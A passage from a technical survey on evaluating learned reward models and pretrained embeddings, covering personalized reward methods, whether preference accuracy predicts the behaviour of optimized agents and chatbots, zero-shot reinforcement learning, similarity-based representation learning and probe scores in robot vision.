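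Variational reward factorization, the method of Lee and colleagues, computes a new user's weights with an encoder instead of fitting them by gradient descent. The encoder turns each of the user's choices into a normal distribution over possible tastes. These distributions are multiplied together, so narrower ones count for more and the result narrows as choices accumulate. A user gets a large weight on a shared basic reward when their distribution is close to that reward's distribution. Computing the weights takes 0.6 milliseconds per user, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that use gradient descent. The training loss also counts a comparison for less when the basic rewards relevant to that user conflict on it.

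On very diverse PersonalLLM users, the method reached 95.1% for unseen users, compared with 90.5% for a general model. On TL;DR the figures were 62.4% and 60.4%, and on PRISM 61.6% and 60.2%. With a single label from each new PRISM user, it scored 1.9 points higher than PAL, the next-best method. The same experiments show why researchers need to test on users left out of training. Shenfeld and colleagues' method reached 94.4% on seen PersonalLLM users but 81.1% on unseen ones, well below the general model.

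PerSPL keeps LoRe's head and also trains on unlabelled responses. Xu and colleagues fit a curve for each user that converts a response's reward into the probability that the user would prefer it. They apply it to thousands of unlabelled responses and retrain with the confident predictions as extra labels. This requires rewards to be comparable between prompts, which ordinary training doesn't ensure, so they add a penalty that pulls the average reward of each labelled pair towards zero. On TL;DR, with 150 labels per seen user, accuracy on unseen users was 69.6% without unlabelled responses. Adding them lowered accuracy to 62.5% without the penalty and raised it to 70.3% with the penalty.

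The least compute-intensive way to get shared features skips the first stage of training. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compute the embedding difference z = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected) for each of 550,000 labelled pairs and find the principal components, the directions in which the differences vary most. These are the eigenvectors of the average of zzᵀ. Each of the first 100 components serves as a separate reward, and a new user's weights on them depend on how well each component fits that user's labels.

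With five labels, this method raised the accuracy of a Gemma reward model from 71.4% to 90.0% on a test of qualities such as humour and scientific rigour. However, a hundred random directions with the same weighting already reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from having many candidates to choose from. This is expected because swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z and leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so apart from a small effect of centring the data, the components don't depend on what anyone preferred. They show how responses differ, which may not match how people's tastes differ. The test also treated each quality as a user, so it doesn't show how well the components fit individual people.

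### How much of the gain is personal

A personal model can beat the original reward model just by learning what people in the new dataset generally like. It should therefore also be compared with one general head trained on the same frozen embedding and the same people's labels. Xu and colleagues report results for all three on unseen users, with Skywork's own head as the original. In the TL;DR row, the seen users gave 150 labels each.

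| Dataset | New users | Labels each | Original head | General head | LoRe | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, near uniform | 100, simulated | 9 | 82.4 | 89.0 | 94.0 | 95.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50, simulated | 10 | 67.4 | 63.2 | 70.1 | 71.2 |
| TL;DR | 20, real | 50 | 64.6 | 65.2 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 19, real | 12 | 76.9 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 81.0 |

On PersonalLLM, about half of PerSPL's gain over the original head is general rather than personal. On HelpSteer2, where simulated users are random weightings of human ratings for five qualities, PerSPL beats the newly trained general head by eight points. That gap exaggerates the benefit of personalization because the baseline is weak. The original head, also a linear head on the same embedding, beats the new one by four points, so PerSPL's lead over the best general head is at most 3.8 points.

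The five-point gain on TL;DR is the best evidence here that a few labels can capture a real person's taste. Part of the gain may come from the baseline, whose accuracy varied by about three points between runs. With the same kind of head and the same labels, PerSPL without unlabelled responses scored 69.6%, two points more than LoRe, so training details alone can change the result by that much. On Chatbot Arena, LoRe leads the general head by 0.3 points, but the test has only 571 comparisons for all 38 users, seen and unseen, which is too few to measure such a small difference.

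Reward basis decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, separates the general and personal parts within one model. It writes each user's weights as

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is shared by everyone and δ_u belongs to one user. Weights may be negative, so two people can have opposite opinions about the same feature, which LoRe's positive weights allow only if it learns a separate feature for each side. Separate penalties limit the size of the two parts. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a general reward model, and the change in accuracy is the personal contribution.

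The test used 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. The full model was three points more accurate than the original Skywork head, but removing the personal part changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Restricting the test to the people with the most labels, or removing the penalty on the personal part, made no difference. LoRe did worse than the original head because it had memorised its training labels. It was 99.5% accurate on those labels and 61% accurate on new ones.

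Next they trained on 140 of the people and adapted to the other 60. The general part alone predicted 66.6% of the new people's choices. Adding personal weights did not improve on this with any number of labels. Accuracy was 65.4% with 5 labels, 65.5% with 10, 66.3% with 25 and 66.1% with 50. A simpler check on PRISM gave a similar result, with a person's own reward direction predicting their choices no better than another randomly chosen user's.

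A null result like this could mean that the method can't find personal tastes. To check, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users who disagreed on 37% of response pairs. A single general direction predicted 52% of their choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. They also planted opposite tastes in two groups of PRISM users, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with the same small number of labels per person. The method can therefore find strong personal tastes, but it might still miss weak ones or those that a linear head on the Skywork embedding can't express.

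By this standard, the 1.4-point gain that Lee and colleagues report on PRISM is hard to interpret. When they replaced their special loss with the ordinary one, accuracy on unseen users fell to 58.1%, two points below the general model. The loss may help by improving the shared features for everyone. Scoring each person's choices with someone else's weights would show how much of the gain comes from personalization.

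### When people agree too much

For judging embeddings, the size of the personal part matters more than which method wins. Suppose new users side with the majority on a share 1 − q of the pairs, and each recorded answer is wrong with probability ε. An embedding that has kept everything personal can reach an accuracy of 1 − ε. One that has kept only what everybody shares can reach (1 − q)(1 − ε) + qε. The difference is

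q(1 − 2ε).

With 10% disagreement and 20% wrong answers, an embedding that represents individuals perfectly would score 6 points higher than one that cannot tell them apart. Most real candidates would fall between these two and differ by less, while standard errors in these experiments are often a point or more.

On PRISM and Community Alignment, the measured part of preferences that is specific to individual users is close to zero, so an embedding with no information about individual tastes would probably score the same. Such datasets can still be used to rank embeddings by how well they capture shared preferences, but ordinary reward benchmarks already do that.

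The way researchers collect data may be partly responsible. Chen and colleagues point out that annotators often follow a strict rubric, so their answers reflect the rubric more than their own taste. On Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices between generated images, PAL matched or beat the best existing models with a single prototype, meaning without any personalization. When they added red and blue filters to the images and gave each of two simulated groups a favourite colour, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy and a general model 75.4%.

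Researchers can choose how much simulated users disagree, but the users' tastes usually have exactly the form that the methods assume. PersonalLLM defines each user's preferences as a weighted sum of ten rewards, and the main experiment of Barreto and colleagues uses a weighted sum of 13 properties. Even simulated users can agree often. When Bose and colleagues paired each simulated user's highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one, a general head predicted 86% of the choices of "very diverse" users. Pairs of middling responses would probably separate the embeddings better. With real people, researchers can do the same by asking many of them about the same contested pairs.

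## The case for judging a representation by the behaviour it leads to

The coffee robot uses its reward model to choose its next movement, and a chatbot's developers use theirs to change what the chatbot writes. Both uses involve optimization, a search for the behaviour with the highest learned reward. This search finds good behaviours, but also ones that the reward model overrates. A fixed test set often doesn't contain these because nobody has recorded them.

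The most direct test is to let a robot or chatbot optimize the learned reward and then score its behaviour by the true reward. The embedding affects the result by limiting which behaviours a head can distinguish. If a spill and a safe delivery have nearly the same embedding, a small head will give them nearly the same reward, and optimizing that reward may well lead to a spill.

### A rare error that optimization finds

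Suppose the coffee robot generates random movements and carries out the one its reward model scores highest. The model ranks 95% of ordinary pairs of movements correctly. But one movement in a thousand passes the mug over the laptop, and the model scores these movements above all others.

A test on random pairs would hardly reveal the problem. Only 0.2% of pairs include such a movement, so getting all of them wrong would lower the reward model's accuracy only from 95% to 94.8%. But the robot picks a bad movement whenever its n candidates include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

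| Candidates | Chance that the mug passes over the laptop |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The reward model and its accuracy are the same in every row. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot also had a highly accurate reward model that badly overrated a movement.

How much a rare error matters depends on the optimizer. Developers usually train chatbots by policy gradient, which samples responses from the chatbot and makes those with above-average reward more likely. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved that errors on responses the chatbot is very unlikely to write at the start barely affect this kind of training. The proof covers a simplified model and requires the starting probability of those responses to be exponentially smaller for longer training runs, so it doesn't rule out the error affecting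 a long run.

### Rewards that fail to train a second agent

Preference-based reinforcement learning often trains an agent and its reward model together. The agent acts, someone compares its movements, the reward model learns from these comparisons, and the agent trains on the updated reward. Researchers usually report how well this agent performs. But the final reward model may be accurate only for the kind of behaviour the agent already shows.

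McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing the final reward model and using it to train a second agent, the *relearner*, from random weights. They generated the labels from a known reward function, so they could score both agents by the true reward.

Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 2,000 comparisons of 50-step movements. They varied the first agent's total training from one million to eight million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five relearners on each. With more training, the first agents performed better but the relearners performed worse, so judging the reward models by the first agent would have favoured those that were worst at training another.

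McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons became too one-sided. A well-trained agent mostly runs well, so the labels contain little information about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with.

McKinney and colleagues' second environment was a grid with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first agents seldom left that room, so the labels hardly covered the outer room and the learned rewards there were largely arbitrary. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, every relearner did at least as well as its first agent. The first agents performed about the same with one network or five, so their scores would not have revealed the difference.

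In a smaller gridworld, however, training the first agent for longer did not harm the relearners, even though the learned reward moved further from the true one by a direct measure of distance. The reward networks in these experiments started from scratch, so the results don't show how often rewards built on a pretrained embedding fail this way. But a pretrained embedding is meant for reuse, so rewards built on it should be able to train new agents. Bayesian REX passed a test of this kind, because Brown and colleagues trained their agents on fixed rewards. McKinney and colleagues cite PEBBLE as a method that researchers have judged by the first agent's performance.

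### Reward-model accuracy and trained chatbots

Researchers could compare reward models without training a chatbot on each one if accuracy on fixed pairs predicted how good the chatbot would be. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, each with a different share of its labels flipped. Each one in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect copies. They measured how much of the possible improvement in true reward a chatbot achieved by optimizing a copy.

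Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this improvement for best-of-n sampling, where the chatbot writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The correlation was 0.61 for PPO, a policy-gradient method, and weakened as Wen and colleagues rewrote more of the test prompts. Some reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different chatbots.

Accuracy would be enough if the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Let d be the share of the learned reward's variance that comes from the true reward. Each unit of learned reward that a search gains then brings d units of true reward on average. The accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π, the same formula as for the embedding with one feature out of four, and solving for d gives

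d = sin²(π(accuracy − 1/2)).

At 75% accuracy, half of any gain in the learned reward is real, and at 95% nearly all of it is. Wen and colleagues' results did not follow this pattern. As optimization got stronger, the true reward fell for some pairs of true and learned rewards but not for others with similar accuracy. The errors must therefore have had some structure that optimization could exploit.

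Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between rewards, which matters for policy gradient. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the *reward variance*, which for two responses y and y′ that the chatbot writes independently to the same prompt is

variance = ½ × average of (r(y) − r(y′))².

If all likely responses get almost the same reward, none stands out from the average and training barely changes the chatbot, even when the ranking is perfect. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as (reward variance)^(−1/3), so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times as long.

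They tested the idea with six reward models and a chatbot based on Pythia 2.8B. Five of the reward models were trained on different mixtures of the chatbot's own responses and other models' responses. The sixth ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave the two responses artificially similar rewards. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's own responses. Combining variance and accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94.

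The negative figure depends on the artificial model. Variance and accuracy on the chatbot's own responses rank the other five models in the same order, so this experiment can't separate their effects in ordinary reward models. A second experiment shows that variance isn't enough either. RM-Gemma-2B, whose embedding had probably lost information about harmfulness, had the highest variance of four public reward models. Chatbots trained with it gained the most learned reward, but not the most true reward.

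The largest comparison is in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which, for most questions, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling. Sixteen candidates rarely include anything unusual, which may be why accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than it predicts PPO results.

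Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models by using each to train a chatbot with PPO. The chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised its average to about 60. The results were much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the chatbot or had been trained on different prompts, even for some of the highest-scoring reward models. Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning.

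The results from 2026 are less favourable to accuracy. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between accuracy and the improvement in true reward was below 0.4 for every language model and sometimes negative. They then stopped counting an error if the wrongly favoured response still scored below the average for the language model's own responses, since training would discourage that response anyway. This usually raised the correlation, but never above 0.4.

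Giving more weight to responses the chatbot was likely to write did not consistently help, so rare responses are probably not the main reason accuracy predicted so poorly here. This limits how far the laptop example applies to chatbots. Shang and colleagues also proved that some errors speed up training. If a chatbot often writes mediocre responses and seldom excellent ones, rewarding the mediocre ones correctly can keep it writing them for a long time, while underrating them pushes it towards the excellent ones.

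Two other results from 2026 are also weak, but each comes from a narrow comparison. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 on one dataset for reward models that explain their verdicts in writing. The models' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a small range tends to lower a correlation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, in which a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

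### One pretraining run, many rewards

Training a new agent for every reward function makes behavioural tests slow. *Zero-shot reinforcement learning* avoids this by preparing a large family of policies in advance, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Suppose the reward in state s is z · φ(s), where φ is the embedding and z a list of weights. If rewards count less by a factor γ for each step into the future, the expected total after taking action a in state s is

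Q(s, a) = E Σ γᵗ z · φ(s_{t+1}) = z · E Σ γᵗ φ(s_{t+1}) = z · F(s, a).

The weights factor out of the sum, as they did in Bayesian REX. F(s, a), known as the agent's *successor features*, is the expected discounted sum of the embeddings it will encounter. In pretraining, researchers use recorded movements without rewards, draw many random z, learn F for each, and train a policy to take the action with the highest z · F. A single network handles every z by taking it as an input. For a new task, researchers supply the reward in a sample of states, find z by linear regression and run the matching policy without further training.

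*Forward–backward representations* learn the embedding at the same time as the policies. They start from the successor measure M(s, a, s′), which is how often the policy will visit state s′ after action a, with later visits counting less. As *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) explains, two networks F and B learn to satisfy

F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ≈ M(s, a, s′)/ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in a reference dataset. The expected total reward is then

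Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · E[r(s′)B(s′)],

with the average taken over the dataset. The weights for a new reward are therefore z = E[r(s)B(s)], an average of embeddings weighted by reward. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this method can in theory represent any reward function, while successor features are restricted to the features they start with. With a limited number of dimensions, though, the representation is only approximate.

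Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, used this approach to compare eight ways of pretraining on 65 tasks, including walking, navigating mazes and moving cubes. Their method, TD-JEPA, trains an embedding to predict the embeddings of states a policy will reach later. On movement tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, it averaged 629 from camera images, compared with 456 for the forward–backward method. When the agents received positions and speeds directly, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 661 and 648.

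An untrained network is as useful a baseline here as in preference tests. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), random features scored 392 on a task where a simulated walker must stand, while three pretrained embeddings scored between 890 and 918.

The newest results show how much the choice of z matters. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a method called BLS. It starts from the least-squares weights and adjusts them until high-reward states score well above low-reward ones, with a penalty for departing from the least-squares predictions. The embeddings and policies don't change. The table gives average success rates, in percent, on the nine maze and object-handling environments of the OGBench benchmark.

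| Embedding | Least squares, Bagatella and colleagues | Least squares, Tu and colleagues | BLS, Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 14.8 | 13.0 | 18.0 |
| ICVF | 30.9 | 25.8 | 28.3 |
| HILP | 38.0 | 31.1 | 39.1 |
| TD-JEPA | 38.0 | 32.6 | 45.3 |
| Forward–backward | 39.0 | 40.8 | 44.8 |

Tu and colleagues found that the forward–backward embedding scored eight points higher than TD-JEPA when z was fitted with least squares, but the two were level when z was fitted with BLS. A researcher comparing embeddings could therefore reach a different conclusion just by changing the fitting method. The two least-squares columns also differ by up to seven points for the same embedding method.

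Least squares finds the weights with the smallest mean squared reward error, which is what a linear probe for the reward would measure. BLS accepts a larger error and gets better behaviour. Tu and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain this:

lost reward ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ × ‖Δr‖∞.

The first factor measures how much the policy's state visits differ from the best policy's, and the second is the largest reward error in any state. A large reward error does not reduce performance if the agent still visits the same states. In these tasks only a few states have high rewards, and least squares can fit them poorly in order to fit the many others better.

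Larger embeddings made the problem worse. In one maze, HILP with least squares succeeded 74% of the time at 50 dimensions and 9% at 500, given the same number of reward samples. With BLS, the rates were 88% and 80%.

These tests usually supply reward values, which people can't easily provide. Bagot and Lefort (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that if the reward comes directly from a user, no dataset of states and rewards exists beforehand. If the reward is linear in the embedding, each exact reward value gives one linear equation for z, so 50 suitable values determine 50 weights. A preference label gives only a noisy inequality. A high zero-shot score therefore shows that an embedding and its policies can serve many rewards, but not that twenty comparisons are enough to find the right one. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free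 Representations to Preferences*, pretrain without rewards, then use preference labels to search for the right policy and fine-tune it. They report better results from limited preferences than earlier methods that learn from recorded data.

### Cost, noise and the choice of optimizer

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sets out the main objections to judging a reward model by a trained policy. Training is expensive and noisy, and the result depends on the algorithm, the network and the amount of computation. People judging the final behaviour may also approve of the same mistakes they approved of when they gave the labels.

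Some behavioural tests take much less computation than others. Best-of-n sampling needs no training, and researchers can store one set of responses and score it with every reward model, as Sun and colleagues did. In zero-shot tests on OGBench, BLS finds the weights for a new reward in less than a second. But each new embedding needs its own set of policies, so this is fast only for testing many rewards on the same embedding.

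Repeating runs reduces noise but takes proportionately more compute. McKinney and colleagues trained 50 relearners for each setting. Tu and colleagues used three runs, and their averages have standard deviations of one or two points, so the half-point difference between the top two embeddings under BLS means little.

The most serious objection is that the results depend on the optimizer. For example, Ellis and colleagues noted that bad behaviour may come from failed training rather than a bad reward. Two control agents help to distinguish these causes. One trains on the true reward with the same algorithm, and if it fails too, the training is probably at fault. The other trains on a trivial reward, such as the same number in every state. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), trivial rewards led to good policies in many standard tasks where agents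 learn from recorded data, so those tasks can't distinguish good learned rewards from bad ones.

Razin and colleagues found that, in the first few passes through the training prompts, a learned reward improved their chatbot faster than the true reward did. A short behavioural test would therefore have rated the true reward below an imperfect copy, so even the true reward's score isn't a reliable upper limit. For a developer with that chatbot and that much computation, the copy was the better choice. But an embedding that many people will reuse also has to work with other agents and longer training, so one optimizer is too narrow a test.

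### When preference accuracy would be enough

Preference accuracy could replace behavioural tests if researchers who knew it could not predict behaviour any better by measuring something else. In best-of-n sampling, perfect accuracy is enough to predict behaviour, because a reward model that ranks every candidate correctly always picks the best one. At 80% or 90% accuracy, behaviour also depends on which pairs the reward model gets wrong.

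The chatbot studies can't settle this for embeddings, because they compared complete reward models that differed in much more than the embedding. A convincing experiment would fit new heads to about thirty embeddings from different kinds of pretraining, using the same held-out reward functions and label budgets for each. A correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.98 with ten embeddings, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 with thirty.

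Researchers would then train new agents on every learned reward, using at least two optimizers, and score them by the true reward. Accuracy would have to predict these scores even among embeddings whose accuracies differ by only a few points, since those are the hard choices in practice. Adding reward variance or a probe score should not improve the predictions. The predictions should also hold as the search grows from, say, 16 candidates to 10,000, at which point the robot almost always carries the mug over the laptop. If the predictions failed only in the larger searches, researchers could add movements found by optimizing earlier reward models to the test pairs and check whether accuracy on the new pairs predicts behaviour better.

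## Experiments that took both measures on the same representations

In SIRL, Bobu and colleagues scored seven versions of an embedding by both feature prediction error (FPE) and test preference accuracy (TPA). The study is the clearest side-by-side comparison of the two measures, although the networks they were measured on differ somewhat.

### Asking which behaviours are alike

A preference label carries information about a feature only if the person giving it cares about that feature. If an owner worries only about the laptop, the robot can't learn about the height of the mug from their labels. Bobu and colleagues therefore show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most alike. The person doesn't have to name any features, and might pair two trajectories that both stay low and far from the laptop, even if the arm takes quite different paths.

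Each answer trains the embedding φ. The distance between two trajectories is the squared distance between their embeddings,

d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖².

If P and Q are the chosen pair and N is the odd one out, the *triplet loss* is

loss = max(d(P, Q) − d(P, N) + α, 0) + max(d(Q, P) − d(Q, N) + α, 0).

The loss is zero when N's distances to P and Q both exceed the distance between P and Q by at least the margin α. Suppose α is 1, P and Q are 1 apart, and N is 1.5 from P and 3 from Q. The term comparing N with Q is zero, but the term comparing N with P is 0.5, so training pushes N away from P and pulls P and Q together. Without the margin, the network could bring the loss to zero on every query by giving all trajectories the same embedding.

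In the simulations, a program answers each query by computing the true features of the three trajectories and pairing the two that are closest. This gives similarity training an advantage on FPE, because an embedding that matched every answer would have to arrange trajectories much as the true features do, and the probe later predicts those same features.

### Two simulated robots

One simulation was the arm with the coffee mug, called JacoRobot. The other was the simpler GridRobot, which crosses a five-by-five grid. Its simulated person cares about the distances to two obstacles and a laptop as well as the tilt of the hand. Every embedding had six numbers, enough for the four true features. Bobu and colleagues compared similarity training with four alternatives:

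- An autoencoder learned to compress trajectories and rebuild them, without any human answers.
- A network learned from the preferences of one simulated person who weighs all four features equally.
- A shared network learned from the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people.
- A network kept its random starting weights.

They also tried starting similarity training from the autoencoder. Similarity training and the preference methods always received the same number of answers, from 100 to 1,000. With 50 simulated people, that left only 2 to 20 answers per person.

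The TPA test used 20 held-out reward functions, with 10 to 190 labels for each. Bobu and colleagues publish the scores as curves and describe them in words, so readers can mainly compare how the methods rank.

With 1,000 answers, similarity training came first on both measures for both robots. Starting from the autoencoder made similarity training worse on both measures for JacoRobot. With only 100 answers, similarity training no longer had an advantage in TPA on JacoRobot.

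The two measures agreed less on GridRobot. Preferences from ten people gave a lower FPE than preferences from one person, but about the same TPA. The two versions of similarity training had similar FPE, but the one that started from the autoencoder had a higher TPA.

Random embeddings did surprisingly well. On GridRobot, the embedding trained on 50 people's preferences had a worse FPE than the random one, probably because each person had given so few answers. On TPA, random embeddings often beat those pretrained on preferences.

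### A study with ten people

Bobu and colleagues then replaced the simulated answers with those of ten people from their campus, most with a technical background. They reduced the arm's task to two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop, and explained both to the participants. Each person answered 100 similarity queries, was given a scenario that implied a preference, such as smoke in the kitchen that made it safer to keep high above the table, and then answered 100 preference queries based on that scenario.

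An embedding trained on all participants' similarity answers had about half the FPE of a random one (p < .0001). Its TPA was also higher, but the evidence was weaker (p = .025 with the participants' own preference labels). In a harder test, Bobu and colleagues trained the embedding on nine people and tested it on the tenth. Its accuracy was almost the same as before and still higher than the random embedding's (p = .043). With simulated labels instead of the participants' own, p fell below .001, which suggests that noise in people's answers hid part of the benefit.

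Based on the test statistics, the choice of embedding accounts for roughly 25% of the variance in accuracy on the participants' labels, 21% for people left out of pretraining, and 47% with simulated labels. The test treated the scores for the two embeddings as if they came from 20 different people, but each participant had supplied a score for both, so a paired test would probably have been more sensitive.

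A large fall in FPE may raise accuracy only slightly. Suppose the features are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the probe's errors are equally large for every feature and independent of each other. Then the arcsine formula for the one-feature embedding applies, and the share of reward variance that the embedding captures is 1 minus the FPE per feature. Halving the FPE per feature from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the best possible accuracy from 78% to 85%, but halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 raises it only from 90% to 93%.

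The held-out test is encouraging for reusing an embedding, because the tenth person had contributed nothing to it. But the researchers had told all ten participants which features mattered and what to want, so the study couldn't show whether the embedding would work for someone who decided these things for themselves.

### Frozen probes and fine-tuned reward models

FPE and TPA differed in what was trained as well as in what was predicted. The table shows what Bobu and colleagues trained on JacoRobot for each measure, with approximate weight counts calculated from the layer sizes they give.

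| | FPE | TPA |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable part on top of the embedding | Linear, 28 weights | Two hidden layers, about 1 million weights |
| Embedding from similarity training | Frozen | Frozen |
| All other embeddings | Frozen | Fine-tuned, about 3 million more weights |

For every method except similarity training, FPE measures the embedding as it was after pretraining, while TPA measures a network whose weights have since changed. This matters most for the random baseline, which was frozen in the FPE test but trained along with the head in the TPA test, making it ordinary reward learning from scratch. Random embeddings often beat preference-trained ones on TPA. This means that pretraining on preferences often gave a worse starting point than random weights, but it doesn't show that frozen random features were better.

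Fine-tuning may also explain why some methods with different FPE had similar TPA, because the preference labels could supply some of what pretraining had missed. The larger head could also help, since on GridRobot it can turn a signed angle into a tilt, which a linear probe can't do.

The mismatch is reasonable because Bobu and colleagues tested each method with both frozen and fine-tuned embeddings and reported whichever worked better. Similarity training did better with frozen embeddings, and all the other methods did better with fine-tuned ones. Similarity training's lead on TPA therefore didn't come from testing the other methods in their weaker setting. But all these reward models had hidden layers, so none of the TPA results used a linear probe, as FPE did.

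Dennler and colleagues later used TPA with participants' own preferences. They asked 25 people to design signals for a small robot that finds lost items by choosing from thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. Their method, CLEA, applies a triplet loss like SIRL's to the behaviours that people tried out and those they ignored. Another 42 people then ranked behaviours, which gave 100 comparisons per person. The study could not report FPE because nobody knew the true features.

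For head movements, CLEA tied for the highest TPA with a random network and with a version of CLEA that included an autoencoder. This test used a network head with two hidden layers. Dennler and colleagues also fitted linear heads and measured how closely the learned weights pointed towards the embedding of each person's favourite behaviour. On embeddings of the same size, a variational version of CLEA came first with 0.377, ahead of the random network (0.272), CLEA alone (0.217) and CLEA with the ordinary autoencoder (0.147). The two tests therefore favoured different embeddings, but they differed in both head and measure, so the head may not be the whole reason.

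### Probe scores and success in visual robot control

Research on robot vision offers many more comparisons of a similar kind. Researchers take existing image networks, train a policy on each to imitate demonstrations, and check whether a score that is easier to compute predicts how often the robot succeeds. Most of these policies involve no learned reward, so the results are evidence about how probe scores relate to behaviour, and only indirectly about preference accuracy.

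In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) trained policies on 15 frozen networks for ten simulated tasks, then changed the lighting and textures or added distracting objects. The standard test of an image network is a linear probe that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. For vision transformers, the design most current image networks use, the probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of success under these changes. How well a network's attention matched the outline of the object, without any training to do so, was a better predictor. But ImageNet probes were available for only ten of the 15 networks, and Burns and colleagues analysed transformers separately from the older convolutional networks, so each correlation is based on few data points.

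A further test compared two networks on a real robot that had to pick up a screwdriver. The network with the better outlines, which was not designed for robots, succeeded in four of ten attempts. The other, which was designed for robot control, never succeeded. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time.

*Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026) used a probe much closer to FPE than object recognition in photographs, which isn't what a robot arm needs most. Linear layers on each frozen network predicted the state of the simulated scene, including the position, orientation, size and material of every object, the lighting, and the robot's pose. The table gives the correlation between several scores and the success of policies trained on nine networks.

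| Score | MetaWorld | RoboCasa | SimplerEnv, Google robot | SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the state of the scene | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Policy trained on five demonstrations per task | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.62 | −0.13 | 0.35 |
| Object segmentation | −0.27 | 0.53 | −0.48 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| ImageNet probe | 0.59 | 0.24 | −0.66 | −0.25 | −0.02 |

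The state probe did best in all four settings. Its scores in the simulated WidowX setting also correlated strongly with success on two real tasks, though for only five networks. With nine networks, a correlation of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.93, so the high correlations across all four settings are more persuasive than any single figure.

Dong and colleagues also gave the probe, but not the policy, a box around each object. The probe therefore tests what a network represents about an object more than whether the network can find it. Averaging over all the features isn't always best, as the weak average of the AtariARI probes also suggests. To measure how much success could be lost through a wrong ranking, Dong and colleagues found, for each network, the largest gap in success rate between it and another network that the probe had ranked in the wrong order. On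 the WidowX tasks, this gap averaged 6.9 percentage points for the full probe and 3.2 for object orientation alone.

The largest comparison supports a more cautious conclusion. *HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on 20 frozen networks for 24 two-handed tasks seen through the robot's own cameras. Its probes were small transformers instead of linear models. One predicted the motion that the robot's controller had commanded between two images, another the robot's joint positions, and a third the position of an object. The table gives rank correlations between probe error and policy success for the image networks, so a strongly negative value means that low probe error is a good predictor of success.

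| What the probe predicts | RoboCasa, one policy per task | RoboCasa, shared policy | RoboTwin, shared policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded motion | −0.38 | −0.47 | −0.75 |
| Robot state | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.62 |
| Object position | Not tested | Not tested | −0.54 |

When Liang and colleagues added three vision-language models, which had the highest success rates on RoboTwin, the correlation for object position weakened from −0.54 to −0.05. ImageNet accuracy was again a poor predictor, with correlations of 0.07 on RoboCasa and 0.38 on RoboTwin (for this measure, positive is better). A developer who trained policies only on the five networks with the lowest motion error would have found one with 53.2% success on RoboTwin, compared with 53.7% for the best of all 20. On RoboCasa, choosing five networks this way did worse than choosing five at random.

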